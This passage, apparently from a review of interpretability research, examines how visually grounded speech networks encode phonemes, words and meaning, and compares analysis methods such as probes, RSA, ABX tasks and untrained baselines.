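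This test cannot show that the network represents the two meanings of a sound differently, because the classifier's input is an average over the whole caption. Even if the network represented "pears" and "pairs" identically, the classifier could identify a caption about pears from its mention of a fruit bowl. The improvement across the layers is in information about the caption's topic.

| Test on synthetic speech | Where the network does best |
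|---|---|
| Utterance length | Layer 2, then level |
| Similarity in spelling | Lower layers, then falling |
| Presence of a word | Layer 4 |
| Human ratings of relatedness | Layer 4, then falling |
| Similarity to the text version on COCO captions | Top of the network |
| Words that sound the same | Higher layers |

As in the phoneme network, later layers thus encode less about form and more about meaning, but here the change is gradual. Layer 4 best reveals which words a caption contains and also best matches human ratings. The two results may have a common cause. Sentences about the same thing tend to share words, so a network that encoded only words would agree with human ratings to some extent. Chrupała and colleagues did not run the tests on an untrained network, a control that the group adopted later.

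### Does the network recognise words?

Training compares whole captions with whole photographs, so a network could in principle do well without recognising single words. Scholten, Merkx and Scharenborg (2020), working in Delft and Nijmegen, tested this in *Learning to Recognise Words using Visually Grounded Speech* by playing isolated words to networks of the same kind. They cut 50 recordings of each of 49 words, such as "bike" and "man", from the Flickr8K test captions and counted how many of the ten closest photographs had captions containing the word. The average was 4.4, but for four words it was near zero.

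Merkx and colleagues had two new speakers record 50 nouns and 50 verbs in isolation, and checked by hand what each test photograph showed. The table gives the share of the ten closest photographs that were correct. "Constant answer" is the score for always returning the same ten photographs, chosen to match as many of the tested words as possible.

| Word form | Trained network | Untrained network | Constant answer |
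|---|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns | 0.519 | 0.137 | 0.278 |
| Plural nouns | 0.479 | 0.140 | 0.267 |
| Verbs, root form | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.188 |
| Verbs ending in "-ing" | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.188 |

The network recognises most nouns, although its training data didn't mark where words begin and end. It failed completely on "river", for which it returned other bodies of water, and on "ball", even though "basketball" scored 0.8. It also failed on most verbs. The verbs it did recognise often had a typical object, such as "surfing" and "skiing", so it may have recognised the surfboard. Merkx and colleagues point out that the image classifier had learned to recognise objects, not actions. Kádár and colleagues had likewise found low omission scores for verbs in Imaginet.

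Both studies also played words one phoneme at a time. The networks often found the right pictures before the word was complete, and did worse while many other words still fitted the sounds played so far. Human listeners show the same effect. The plural ending slightly changed which pictures the network returned. Several examples of the thing appeared in 49 percent of the correct photographs for plural nouns, compared with 43 percent for singular nouns. This difference is reliable, but far too small to suggest that the network can consistently tell singular from plural.

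### Learning from a cartoon

A caption describes its picture, but parents and children often talk about things that are not there. In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) therefore trained a network on the children's cartoon, whose characters talk about past events and plans. For example, Daddy Pig explains that they must clean up before Mummy Pig sees the mess. The researchers used ten hours of dialogue for training, cut into clips of about 2.3 seconds without regard to sentence boundaries.

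When George is on screen in the cartoon, his voice is often on the soundtrack, so a network could match sound and video by voice alone. Spoken captions avoid this problem. Nikolaus and colleagues tested their network on the narrator, who describes the action and does not appear in the training data. The network combined wav2vec 2.0 for the sound with a video encoder trained to recognise actions, and used the same kind of margin loss as the 2017 network. Given a clip of narration and 100 video clips, it ranked the right video in the top ten 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

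To test single words, Nikolaus and colleagues looked for pairs of phrases that differ in one word, such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". The network heard one phrase and had to choose between the videos for the two phrases. They also tested each pair with the other phrase, so a preference for one of the videos could not help. Accuracy was 0.80 for nouns and 0.79 for verbs, with chance at 0.5. The network did worst on words such as "house", "car" and "cake". "House" referred to entrances, interiors and whole buildings, and sometimes to a house that wasn't on screen. The network did best on words like "ice" and "sand", whose referents were always visible and looked alike. The scores may be slightly too high, because the phrases came from the same narration used to choose the best stage of training.

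Playing the video frames in random order lowered verb accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.78, so the success with verbs may owe little to movement. The test clips lasted less than half a second on average, too short for much movement, and frame order did help with longer clips. The seemingly poor verb results with photographs are hard to compare with these, because choosing between two clips is easier than finding an action among 1,000 photographs.

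Most of the network's ability depends on what wav2vec 2.0 had learned from unlabelled read speech before it was trained on the cartoon. When both encoders started from random weights, accuracy fell to 0.56 for nouns and verbs alike, barely above chance. It was 0.69 with only the video encoder pretrained and 0.75 with only the audio encoder pretrained. Grounding also helped. When Nikolaus and colleagues froze the wav2vec 2.0 weights, so that training on the cartoon could not change them, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for nouns and from 0.79 to 0.71 for verbs.

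### What pictures change in a speech model

In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) of the University of Amsterdam tested whether training with pictures adds information about meaning to a speech model already trained on audio alone. They used two pairs of networks. In the first, FaST-VGS+ starts from the weights of wav2vec 2.0 and continues training on speech and on images with spoken captions. In the second, VG-BERT does much the same for BERT, a model of written text.

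They first used centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA, to compare how the speech and text models arrange more than 9,500 different words. FaST-VGS+ resembled the text models more than wav2vec 2.0 did. To find out why, they then looked at pairs of words. Relative to random pairs, recordings of the same word had become much more similar, but synonyms had not, and in the later layers their similarity fell slightly. A text model starts with the same symbol for every occurrence of a word, so a speech model can come to resemble it just by representing different recordings of a word more alike.

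Comparing whole vectors might miss meaning that occupies only a few dimensions. Sauter and colleagues therefore took recordings of 117 words in nine groups, such as musical instruments, vegetables and emotions. They fitted a projection that separates the groups as well as possible and measured how tightly each group clusters. The score can range from −1 to 1, and the table gives the score for each model's best layer.

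| Model | Concrete groups | Abstract groups |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+ (speech with pictures) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| VG-BERT (text with pictures) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The text model formed better clusters when trained with pictures, while the speech model formed much worse ones. The absolute scores should be read with caution, because a projection of 768-number vectors has a lot of freedom when it has only 117 words to separate, and Sauter and colleagues checked its robustness by leaving out whole groups rather than by testing new words. This affects all four models, so it does not explain why the two pairs move in opposite directions. FaST-VGS+ also had additional training on audio, and without a model that received the extra audio but no pictures, one cannot be sure that the pictures caused the decline.

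Sauter and colleagues suggest that the semantic structure in wav2vec 2.0 sits in a small part of its middle layers, while grounding acts on output representations dominated by sound. The margin loss may be another reason. To find a photograph of a violin, a network has to map every recording of "violin" to the same place. The loss does not require it to put "violin" near "piano" unless the two appear in similar pictures, and pictures help little with words like "justice" or "honesty".

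On this reading, the result is more consistent with the 2017 findings than it seems. Chrupała and colleagues showed that meaning becomes easier to find in the higher layers of a grounded network. But they did not compare that network with one trained on audio alone, and they tested it on sentences much like its training captions, where recognising the words reveals much of the meaning. Grounding seems to be good at teaching a speech model which stretches of sound are the same word, but the evidence that it teaches relations between meanings is weak.

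Even for word identity, training on text works better than training on pictures. In his follow-up study, Chrupała could identify the speaker from a picture-trained network's utterance embedding with an accuracy of 0.297, although the speaker's voice doesn't help find the picture. When he also trained the network to match speech with written sentences, speaker identification accuracy fell to 0.101, and recall at 10 on Flickr8K's validation photographs rose from 0.218 to 0.279. Transcribed audiobooks worked as well as the captions' own transcriptions. He concluded that text helps mainly by steering the network towards symbol-like representations, rather than by supplying more data.

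### Synthetic voices and a child's input

Most of the layer results, including all those on sentence similarity and homonyms, come from the single synthetic voice. In three studies of word recognition, the network trained on synthetic speech scored highest. William Havard and colleagues tested that network on isolated nouns and reported a median of eight correct photographs out of ten. With human speech, Scholten and colleagues found a median of four, and Merkx and colleagues found a median of six for singular nouns. The studies used different words and photographs, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how much the synthetic voice helps.

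Human recordings have since become available on the same scale. SpokenCOCO contains 605,000 of the COCO captions, read aloud by more than 2,300 people, so its speech is still not conversational. The Places collection contains descriptions of photographs by 2,683 speakers in their own words, but as Chrupała notes, it has no reliable transcriptions, which makes many analyses difficult.

Captions would differ from what children hear even if the voice were better. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. They paired each utterance with a video frame and used a commercial AI model to classify whether the words referred to something visible. The model classified 10 percent of the pairs this way, and a check by human raters put the true figure at about 16 percent.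 In a caption dataset, the figure is close to 100 percent.

A network trained on all the pairs still chose the right picture out of four for a word in 81.6 percent of cases. Training on the relevant pairs alone raised this to 88.8 percent, while removing them caused a steep drop. A network can therefore learn from loosely connected speech and vision, but most of what it learns comes from a small share of caption-like moments. This gives some support to using captions as a simplification.

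The same study casts doubt on the visual half of these models. The 81.6 percent score required an image encoder trained on 1.7 billion images from the internet. Encoders trained only on the children's own videos led to far lower scores, regardless of the amount of data. The 2017 network and its successors nearly all rely on image classifiers trained with far more labelled pictures than any child receives, so they start with much of the visual problem already solved.

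Frank and colleagues in turn simplified the sound by giving their network transcribed words. Räsänen's (2026) review, *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual*, leaves out models with such input on the grounds that nobody has explained how infants would arrive at discrete units. An infant has to find the words in the sound and the objects in the scene, and work out which belong together. The 2017 network has to find the words, but every caption it receives is about the picture. The cartoon study combines raw sound with loosely related pictures, but its drawings are schematic and its audio encoder was pretrained on read speech.

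## Phonemes inside the speech and image network

Chrupała and colleagues measured form only coarsely when they tested the layers of their speech network, using a caption's length, spelling and words. In the same year, Alishahi and colleagues looked for phonemes in the version trained on synthetic COCO captions, although its training task does not involve phonemes. Their four experiments compare the MFCC input with the convolutional layer and the five recurrent layers, and two also include the final utterance embedding.

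### Decoding phonemes from the layers

For the first experiment, Alishahi and colleagues ran 5,000 captions from the validation data through the network and used forced alignment to find the positions that belong to each phoneme. They averaged the vectors at those positions to get one vector for each occurrence of a phoneme. Positions in the network are 30 milliseconds apart, so a 60-millisecond /d/ covers about two of them.

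The probe was a logistic regression. For each possible phoneme, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, then predicts the phoneme with the highest sum. Alishahi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

Phonemes were easiest to decode from recurrent layers 1 and 2. Accuracy fell in the layers above, though the top recurrent layer still retained a good deal of phoneme information. Accuracy was much lower for the MFCCs and the convolutional layer. Alishahi and colleagues published the error rates only as a plot. Khorrami and Räsänen (2021), in *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?*, read the plot as showing about 50 percent accuracy for the MFCCs and 77.5 percent for the best recurrent layers. Always guessing the most frequent phoneme would give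 11 percent accuracy.

Some of the jump from 50 to 77.5 percent may have little to do with phonemes. Averaging hurts the MFCCs because it erases the order of events within a sound. The vowel in "my" glides from one tongue position to another, and a /b/ is a near-silence followed by a burst. A recurrent layer carries earlier input forward, so its average keeps a trace of that order and of the preceding phonemes, which help the probe guess the current one. The probe also gets 512 numbers from a recurrent layer but only 13 from the MFCCs. Comparing the recurrent layers with each other is safer, since they are all the same size.

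### The ABX task

The second experiment, an ABX task, needs no trained probe. The network processes three recordings, A, B and X, and the experimenter checks whether the activations for X are closer to those for A or B. Alishahi and colleagues used synthesised consonant-vowel syllables. In one triple, A is "be", B is "me" and X is "my". "Me" and "my" share a phoneme, while "be" and "my" share none, so the answer counts as correct if "my" is closer to "me".

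Suppose a layer had only two numbers, one for the vowel and one for the consonant, and placed "be" at (0, 0), "me" at (0, 3) and "my" at (4, 3). "My" would be 4 from "me" and 5 from "be", so the closer word would be "me", the correct answer. If the following vowel changed the /m/ so much that "my" ended up at (4, 1), the distances would be about 4.5 and 4.1, and the answer would be wrong because "be" would be closer. The task therefore tests whether a layer represents a phoneme similarly in different contexts, as listeners do with the /d/ in /di/ and /du/.

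The group took all the consonant-vowel syllables in American English and removed those whose spelling the synthesiser could not read unambiguously. The remaining syllables gave 34,288 triples. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Representation | Share of triples correct |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
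| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Utterance embedding | 0.67 |

The layers rank in the same order as in the decoding results, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Here the top recurrent layer is barely better than the MFCCs, and the embedding is worse. The score may be a little unfair to the embedding, because the network learned to weight positions in whole captions and here the input is a single syllable.

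"Be" and "me" are fairly easy to tell apart because /b/ is a plosive and /m/ a nasal. The shared phoneme can also be the vowel, as in "bee", "bay" and "may", where "bay" and "may" belong together. The task is harder, and more informative, when the competing phonemes belong to the same class. On these same-class triples, vowels were the easiest to tell apart, and Räsänen puts their accuracy at over 90 percent in the early layers, but their accuracy also fell the most in the higher layers. Accuracy for fricatives such as /s/ and /f/ and approximants such as /l/ and /w/ started low in the MFCCs and peaked around recurrent layer 2. The results for nasals and affricates were erratic, probably because there were so few triples. No English syllable begins with the "ng" of "sing", so the only nasal comparison is /m/ against /n/.

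ABX scores from different studies are often not comparable. In the standard version from the ZeroSpeech challenges, a series of competitions for learning from untranscribed speech, the neighbouring sounds stay the same. *fastabx* (2025) gives the example of telling recordings of /bag/ from recordings of /beg/. Alishahi and colleagues deliberately changed the neighbouring sound, so their score of 0.84 doesn't show how the network would do on the standard test.

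The ABX task is also one of the few speech methods that have since been applied to text. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) uses it on multilingual text models, with separate tasks for sensitivity to the language of a text and to its meaning.

### How the network arranges the phonemes

In the third experiment, Alishahi and colleagues averaged all occurrences of each phoneme into a single vector and measured the distances between these vectors in every layer. They borrowed the idea from a study by Bahar Khalighinejad and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people listened to continuous speech and found that the responses were organised by phonetic features.

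The distances in every layer correlated significantly with the distances between the MFCCs, most strongly in the lower layers. So part of the network's arrangement of phonemes comes from the sound itself.

The next step was hierarchical clustering, which starts with each phoneme in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases spread the least, until all the phonemes are in one tree. The tree for the first hidden layer largely matched linguists' six classes: vowels, approximants, nasals, plosives, fricatives and affricates. The main exception was that /b/ and /g/ were grouped with vowels pronounced with rounded lips and the tongue drawn back, an understandable error because these sounds share lip movements or tongue positions.

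To compare the layers, the group cut each tree into as many clusters as there are classes and computed the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often the tree and the linguists agree on whether two phonemes belong together, corrected for chance agreement. The match dropped from the MFCCs to the convolutional layer and improved markedly at recurrent layer 1. Alishahi and colleagues suspect that the averaging and the convolutional layer's coarser time steps lowered its score.

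I would be wrong to conclude from the tree that the network sorts sounds into phonemes.

The researchers grouped the sounds by phoneme before clustering, so the experiment can only show how the network arranges categories that linguists supplied.

### Synonyms and the attention layer

The last experiment tests how long the network preserves the form of a word when the meaning stays the same. Alishahi and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary database, to find 25 pairs of synonyms in the captions: 21 pairs of nouns, two of verbs and two of adjectives. Both words had to occur more than 20 times and differ clearly in form, which ruled out "donut" and "doughnut". Their conference slides, *Encoding of Phonology in an RNN model of Grounded Speech*, list all the pairs, including "sofa" and "couch", "cut" and "slice", and "big" and "large".

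For each pair, they took every caption that contained one of the words and synthesised it once with each word, for example as "a girl looking at a photo" and "a girl looking at a picture". They then trained a logistic regression to predict, from a single vector per caption, which of the two words the caption contained. The vector was either the average over all positions in a layer or the utterance embedding. Each pair had an average of 672 training captions.

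The rest of the caption is identical, unlike in the earlier test on words that sound the same, so only the word itself can reveal the answer.

The error rate was small in all five recurrent layers, lower than for the MFCCs or the convolutional layer, but rose clearly in the utterance embedding. Alishahi and colleagues conclude that the attention layer, which computes the weighted sum over positions, concentrates on meaning and filters out much of the form. Räsänen goes further in a review, saying that the ability to tell synonyms apart has disappeared by the end of the network. The plot does not support that, because the error rate remains well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

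A plain average of the top recurrent layer's vectors still separates the synonyms well, so the loss must come mostly from the weights. The network may give high weights to positions where the vector reflects meaning, or it may give low weights to the word's position, which would remove its meaning along with its form. Running the same test on words with different meanings, such as "dog" and "cat", would help to decide between these explanations, but the study does not do this.

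The information that remains in the embedding could also be about meaning rather than form. People may use "rug" and "carpet" for slightly different things, and if they do, training on photographs gives the network a reason to represent the two words differently.

### Why a picture task might produce phonemes

To match captions with photographs, the network has to distinguish "bear" from "pear", since confusing them would bring a caption closer to the wrong picture. It also has to recognise "bear" as the same word after "brown" and "polar", although the neighbouring sounds alter the signal. Because the difference between /b/ and /p/ matters in many other words, the network can use a layer that separates these sounds for its whole vocabulary, which is more efficient than learning the full sound of every word from scratch.

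Räsänen calls early phonetic knowledge a "prerequisite" that emerges because it helps to link speech with meaning. He and Khorrami had earlier proposed the latent language hypothesis, that linguistic units can arise as by-products of predicting what one will hear or see. Some evidence comes from a 2023 study Räsänen reviews, in which Khorrami and colleagues varied how much a network learned from audio alone and how much from audio with pictures. In every case, the network learned first to distinguish phonemes, then to distinguish words, and then to connect words with pictures.

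This explains why the network should separate sounds that distinguish words, but not why it should represent phonemes as categories. It could also store syllables or finely graded acoustic detail, and a probe could decode phonemes from either. Räsänen notes that it is unclear whether even infants rely on categorical representations of speech sounds.

The experiment with /ba/ and /pa/ suggests a sharper test, in which one could lengthen the delay in small steps before the vocal cords vibrate and see whether the activations change abruptly near 25 milliseconds. In 1971, Peter Eimas and colleagues found that infants of one and four months changed how much they sucked when a new syllable was on the other side of that boundary from the previous one, but not when it was on the same side. Alishahi and colleagues cite both experiments as background, but their stimuli don't include sounds between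 /ba/ and /pa/.

### Information that the network may not use

The network does not necessarily use all the information that can be decoded from it. Each recurrent layer adds its input to its output, so information from layer 1 can reach layer 5 even if the layers in between do not use it. Alishahi and colleagues were surprised to find so much phoneme information at the top of the network, and this copying could account for some of it.

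Distance measures and probes can also give different results about how prominent phonetic information is. Sauter and colleagues built 14 groups of similar-sounding words, such as "handshake", "handbrake" and "handbook". In the full vectors of wav2vec 2.0 and of its picture-trained successor, these groups did not cluster tightly, but a projection fitted to the group labels separated them well. Phonetic information can thus be easy to decode while having only a modest influence on overall similarity. Because the ABX task and the clustering depend on overall similarity, they provide evidence of the information's prominence in the 2017 network that the probe alone could not, though they do not show that the network uses it.

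To show that the network uses phoneme information, one would have to change that information and see how the choice of picture changes. William Havard and colleagues came closer to this with a network of the same family, by playing it words with the beginning or the end cut off. Räsänen reports that the beginnings mattered much more for finding the right picture. The network evidently depends on those sounds, but cutting the recording removes everything in that stretch, including whatever is specific to the word or syllable. To isolate phonemes, one would have to remove only the directions that the probe relies on from the activations.

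### One voice and no untrained network

All four experiments use a single synthetic voice. Chrupała notes that the captions also lack variation in tempo, hesitations and noise. *Neural approaches to spoken content embedding* (2023) describes a version of the ABX task in which A and B come from one speaker and X from another. This version is impossible with one voice, so the 2017 experiments, which show some tolerance of neighbouring sounds, could not test tolerance of different speakers, which is arguably the harder problem.

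Alishahi and colleagues chose synthetic speech because it let them produce controlled syllables and swap single words in a caption. They argued that any one experiment may mislead and that agreement between several should increase confidence. Agreement does help rule out flaws specific to one experiment, but it cannot rule out effects of the synthetic voice, because all the experiments used the same one.

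Khorrami and Räsänen later trained convolutional and recurrent networks on both synthetic and human speech. Phoneme information was again most prominent in the early layers, with syllables in the middle and words deeper in the network. The pattern was similar for both kinds of speech, and it also held for recordings of adults talking to infants, which the networks had not been trained on. The order of phonemes, syllables and words across the layers therefore does not seem to be an artefact of the synthesiser, though the accuracies might be.

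A comparison with an untrained network is missing. A recurrent layer with random weights also turns 13 numbers into 512 and mixes in earlier sounds, so some of the recurrent layer's advantage over the MFCCs could exist before training.

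## Untrained baselines and disagreement between analysis methods

The 2017 experiments did not show how much of the network's phoneme information came from training. To examine this in newer networks, Chrupała and colleagues ran every analysis in *Analyzing analytical methods* twice, once on the trained network and once on a copy with random weights. None of the phoneme studies they reviewed had made this comparison. The effect of training appeared large or small depending on the analysis method.

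### Three networks and four analyses

The first network is a speech recogniser with 12 transformer layers in its encoder. It was trained on LibriSpeech and has a word error rate of 2.6 percent on the clean test recordings. The second matches the spoken Flickr8K captions with photographs, like the group's 2017 network, but has four GRU layers that process the caption in both directions. The third is a speech recogniser designed to resemble the second, with almost the same recurrent encoder, and was trained on the same recordings paired with their written captions. Its word error rate of 24.4 percent is poor, but comparing it with the second network shows how the two training tasks differ in their effects with little else changed. The first network differs from the other two in both training data and architecture.

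Chrupała and colleagues applied both the decoding probe and RSA at two scopes, local (single frames) and global (one vector for the whole utterance).

| Scope | Decoding probe | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Predict the phoneme at a frame | Check whether frames with the same phoneme have similar activations |
| Global | Predict which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance | Check whether utterances with similar phoneme strings have similar activations |

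The researchers reduced each utterance to one vector by averaging its activations over time, either equally or with learned weights. The learned weights gave more erratic results because they are harder to train.

### How the scores are computed

Global RSA uses the string similarity introduced earlier, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. For example, "cat" (/kæt/) and "tack" (/tæk/) differ by two substitutions and have three phonemes each, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. For the global probe, the two words have identical labels because they contain the same three phonemes. Of the two global analyses, only RSA is therefore sensitive to phoneme order.

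For the probes, the score is the relative error reduction described earlier. If $e_0$ is the error rate of the constant answer and $e$ that of the probe, then

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{e_0 - e}{e_0}$$

Suppose a phoneme occurs in 90 percent of captions. Always answering "present" is correct 90 percent of the time but scores 0, and a probe that is correct 95 percent of the time scores 0.5.

Another formula deals with a possible confound in the picture-trained network. Captions of similar photographs tend to share words, and therefore phonemes. A network that represented only what the photographs look like would still show some correlation with phoneme strings. The coefficient of partial determination measures what the activations add once visual similarity is taken into account:

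$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = 1 - \frac{E_{XZ}}{E_Z}$$

Both errors come from linear regressions that predict the similarity of two phoneme strings. $E_Z$ is the squared error when the regression uses only $Z$, the similarity of the image features, and $E_{XZ}$ is the squared error when it also uses $X$, the similarity of the activations. If the error were 100 with $Z$ alone and 91 with both, the coefficient would be 0.09. Its square root, 0.3, can be read much like a correlation.

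Activations in the top recurrent layers contributed substantially beyond visual similarity, so the pictures alone don't explain the correlation with phoneme strings. But this does not show that the network represents phonemes rather than whole words. Two captions that mention a dog share the phonemes of "dog", so a network that stored the word as a single unit would produce the same result.

### Random weights in recurrent networks and transformers

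In every layer of the picture-trained network, the local probe scored nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones. The recurrent recogniser showed the same general pattern. In the global analyses, the scores of the trained and random versions diverged, starting at the first recurrent layer. Chrupała and colleagues note that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training has only a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

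They suggest two reasons why a random recurrent network helps a probe. Each layer recombines its input features in many new ways, some of which happen to make phonemes easier to separate, and each position receives information from earlier ones. Suppose the input is loudness, and a recurrent unit adds half of its previous value to each new input. A burst after silence (0, 0, 8) and a steady vowel (8, 8, 8) have the same loudness in the third frame, but the unit's values there are 8 and 14, so a linear probe can tell them apart even though the unit is untrained. Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they keep a recurrent network random and train only a simple model on its activations.

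In a random transformer, phonemes do not become easier to decode with depth. Each layer mixes information from the entire utterance into every position without favouring nearby positions, so the activations are close to random. The local probe's results therefore differed clearly between the trained and random transformers.

*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar contrast in HuBERT. The early convolutional layers of a HuBERT with random weights already made certain consonants easy to tell apart, but its transformer layers did much worse than those of a trained HuBERT. This fits the explanation, since convolutional layers also combine each position with its immediate neighbours.

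The global analyses give random recurrent networks low scores because averaging over an utterance pulls their activations towards zero. RSA also separated the trained and random networks, and it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. This suggests that the gap between the networks reflects phonology and not just the small size of the averaged vectors, which could make a probe harder to train.

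A small gap in the local scores is also ambiguous. It could mean that training adds little, or that recognising phonemes from frames is so easy for a probe that there is little room for improvement.

### Why local RSA failed

Local RSA gave low correlations for all three networks, and hardly distinguished trained from random weights. Chrupała and colleagues think the reason may be statistical. Two frames either have the same phoneme or they do not, so the phoneme similarity is 1 or 0, and for randomly chosen frames it is nearly always 0. The correlation with such a variable is

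$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average activation similarities of pairs with the same and with different phonemes, $s$ is the standard deviation over all pairs and $p$ is the share of pairs with the same phoneme. Suppose the two averages are one standard deviation apart, which is a sizeable difference. If half of the pairs matched, the correlation would be 0.5. If only 4 percent matched, it would be 0.2.

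The all-or-nothing labels also treat /b/ and /p/ as no more alike than /b/ and a vowel, so a network does not score higher for placing similar consonants near each other. Global RSA avoids the statistical problem because edit distances between captions take many values, but it also ignores similarity between consonants, since every substitution counts the same.

Chrupała and colleagues end with three recommendations, which they call tentative:

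1. Run every analysis on a randomly initialised network as a baseline.
2. Do not rely on a single method, even a widely used one such as the local probe.
3. Use global analyses to complement local ones.

### Vector quantisation

A year later the group applied the first two recommendations to networks forced to use discrete units. Linguists describe speech with symbols, but a network's activations are continuous. Vector quantisation makes the network produce symbols too. A quantisation layer has a codebook, a list of $K$ vectors adjusted during training, and replaces each activation vector with the nearest vector in the codebook. With the codebook (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the activation (3, 1) becomes (4, 0), or code 2. The layer thus turns a recording into a sequence of code numbers.

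Harwath, Hsu and Glass (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech*, put several such layers into a network that matches speech with images. They reported that codes in a lower layer correspond to speech sounds and codes in a higher layer to words. Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, asked how much such findings depend on the codebook's size, the layer's position and the metric.

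They trained two kinds of network, with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 entries. One was the picture-matching network from the 2020 study, with a quantisation layer after its first, second or third GRU layer. The other learned to reconstruct audio from its own codes and had only one place for the quantisation layer. They trained each version three times and compared it with untrained copies.

### Four metrics and where they conflict

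Two of the four metrics are the local probe, which here predicts a phoneme from a single code, and RSA on whole captions. Because the codes are symbols, RSA can use edit distance for the code sequences as well as for the phoneme strings. The third metric is the ABX task in its ZeroSpeech form, such as telling /beg/ from /bag/, again by edit distance. The fourth is normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing the code $X$ reduces uncertainty about the phoneme $Y$:

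$$\mathrm{NMI}(X;Y) = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X) + H(Y)}$$

$I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if codes and phonemes are unrelated and 1 if they match one to one. The probe and NMI should agree, because all a classifier can learn from a single code is how often each phoneme goes with it. In the experiments they did agree. For the picture-matching network, the other metrics gave different answers:

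| Metric | Best position of the layer | Effect of codebook size | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and NMI | After GRU layer 1 or 2 | Larger is better | Clearly below the better trained versions |
| RSA | Layer 3 does as well as layer 2 | After layer 1, medium sizes are best | Very low |
| ABX | After GRU layer 1 or 2 | Weak, and different for each layer | Closer to the trained networks |

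Higy and colleagues attribute the difference between RSA and the probe to what they call the purity of the representation. If a network uses code 17 for /b/ in one person's voice and code 40 for /b/ in another's, a probe learns that both codes mean /b/ without losing accuracy. But edit distance counts the codes as different, so the same sentence from two speakers seems less similar and the RSA score falls.

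The codes support this explanation. A classifier identified the speaker best from codes after layer 1, especially with large codebooks, while training had removed nearly all speaker information from codes after layer 3. This would explain why layer 3 does relatively well on RSA and why the largest codebooks do not help after layer 1. It also explains the low RSA scores of untrained networks, whose codes contain phoneme information mixed with much other information. Higy and colleagues suggested testing the explanation on artificial representations of known purity but left this for later work.

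So the probe and RSA can give different results without either being wrong. The probe and NMI are better suited to testing whether phonemes can be extracted from the codes, and RSA to testing whether the codes behave like phonemes.

### Short recordings and large codebooks

The disagreement with ABX is more worrying, because it seems to come from the length of the recordings. ABX used three-phoneme segments, while the other metrics used whole captions. When Higy and colleagues computed RSA on the three-phoneme segments, it correlated with ABX at 0.93 across the versions of the picture-matching network, compared with only 0.16 for RSA on whole captions.

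One possible reason was that the network had never processed such short recordings in training. To test this, they ran whole captions through the network and cut the segments out of the resulting code sequences. The correlation between ABX and caption-level RSA was still only 0.14, so the unfamiliar input did not explain the low correlation.

Their explanation is that edit distance becomes unreliable when sequences are short and the codebook is large. With 32 codes, for example, two recordings of /beg/ might become 7–12–5 and 7–12–9, and /bag/ might become 7–3–20. The distance between the two recordings of /beg/ is 1/3, and the distance from the second one to /bag/ is 2/3, so ABX gives the right answer.

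With 1,024 codes, the network can make much finer distinctions, and the same recordings might become 310–87–554, 311–902–41 and 640–15–733. No two sequences share a code, so all the distances are 1. Codes 310 and 311 may stand for almost identical vectors, but edit distance doesn't reflect this. ABX scores the tie as half an error, the same as guessing.

Whole captions produce long sequences that usually share some codes, so their distances remain informative. The measured distances fit this account. For the picture-matching network with quantisation after layer 1, the skew of the distances between short segments went from −1.66 with 32 codes to −7.92 with 1,024 codes, where nearly all the distances were at or close to the maximum. For whole captions with 1,024 codes, the skew was −1.40.

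A large codebook can also score badly for other reasons, as it did in the audio-reconstruction network. ABX and RSA agreed whichever recordings RSA used (0.92 and 0.93), and both gave small codebooks higher scores. On ABX, the largest codebook did no better than an untrained network. Edit distances between whole captions were well spread out in this network, so the decline in RSA must have another cause. One possible cause is speaker information, which this network's codes also contain.

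Higy and colleagues recommend the probe or NMI for short segments, especially when codebooks differ in size. Their results also weaken the idea that such codes are phonemes. The highest RSA correlations were around 0.3 and the highest NMI values slightly above 0.25. Most quantised versions of the picture-matching network also found the right photograph less often than a version without quantisation.

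### What an untrained baseline leaves open

An untrained copy of a network receives the same input and has the same architecture and activation vector length as the trained one, and the analyst applies the same probe to both. If the trained network scores clearly higher, these shared properties cannot explain the difference. The baseline is especially useful because analysts cannot predict its value.

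Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from the hundredth training step, when the networks had learned very little. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The score for phoneme identity rose from about 0.18 to 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 in HuBERT. The score for phoneme boundary positions started at 0.65 to 0.68 and ended at 0.79 and 0.76, respectively. Because the starting scores differed so much, a score of 0.7 would be strong evidence of learning for phoneme identity but almost none for boundary positions.

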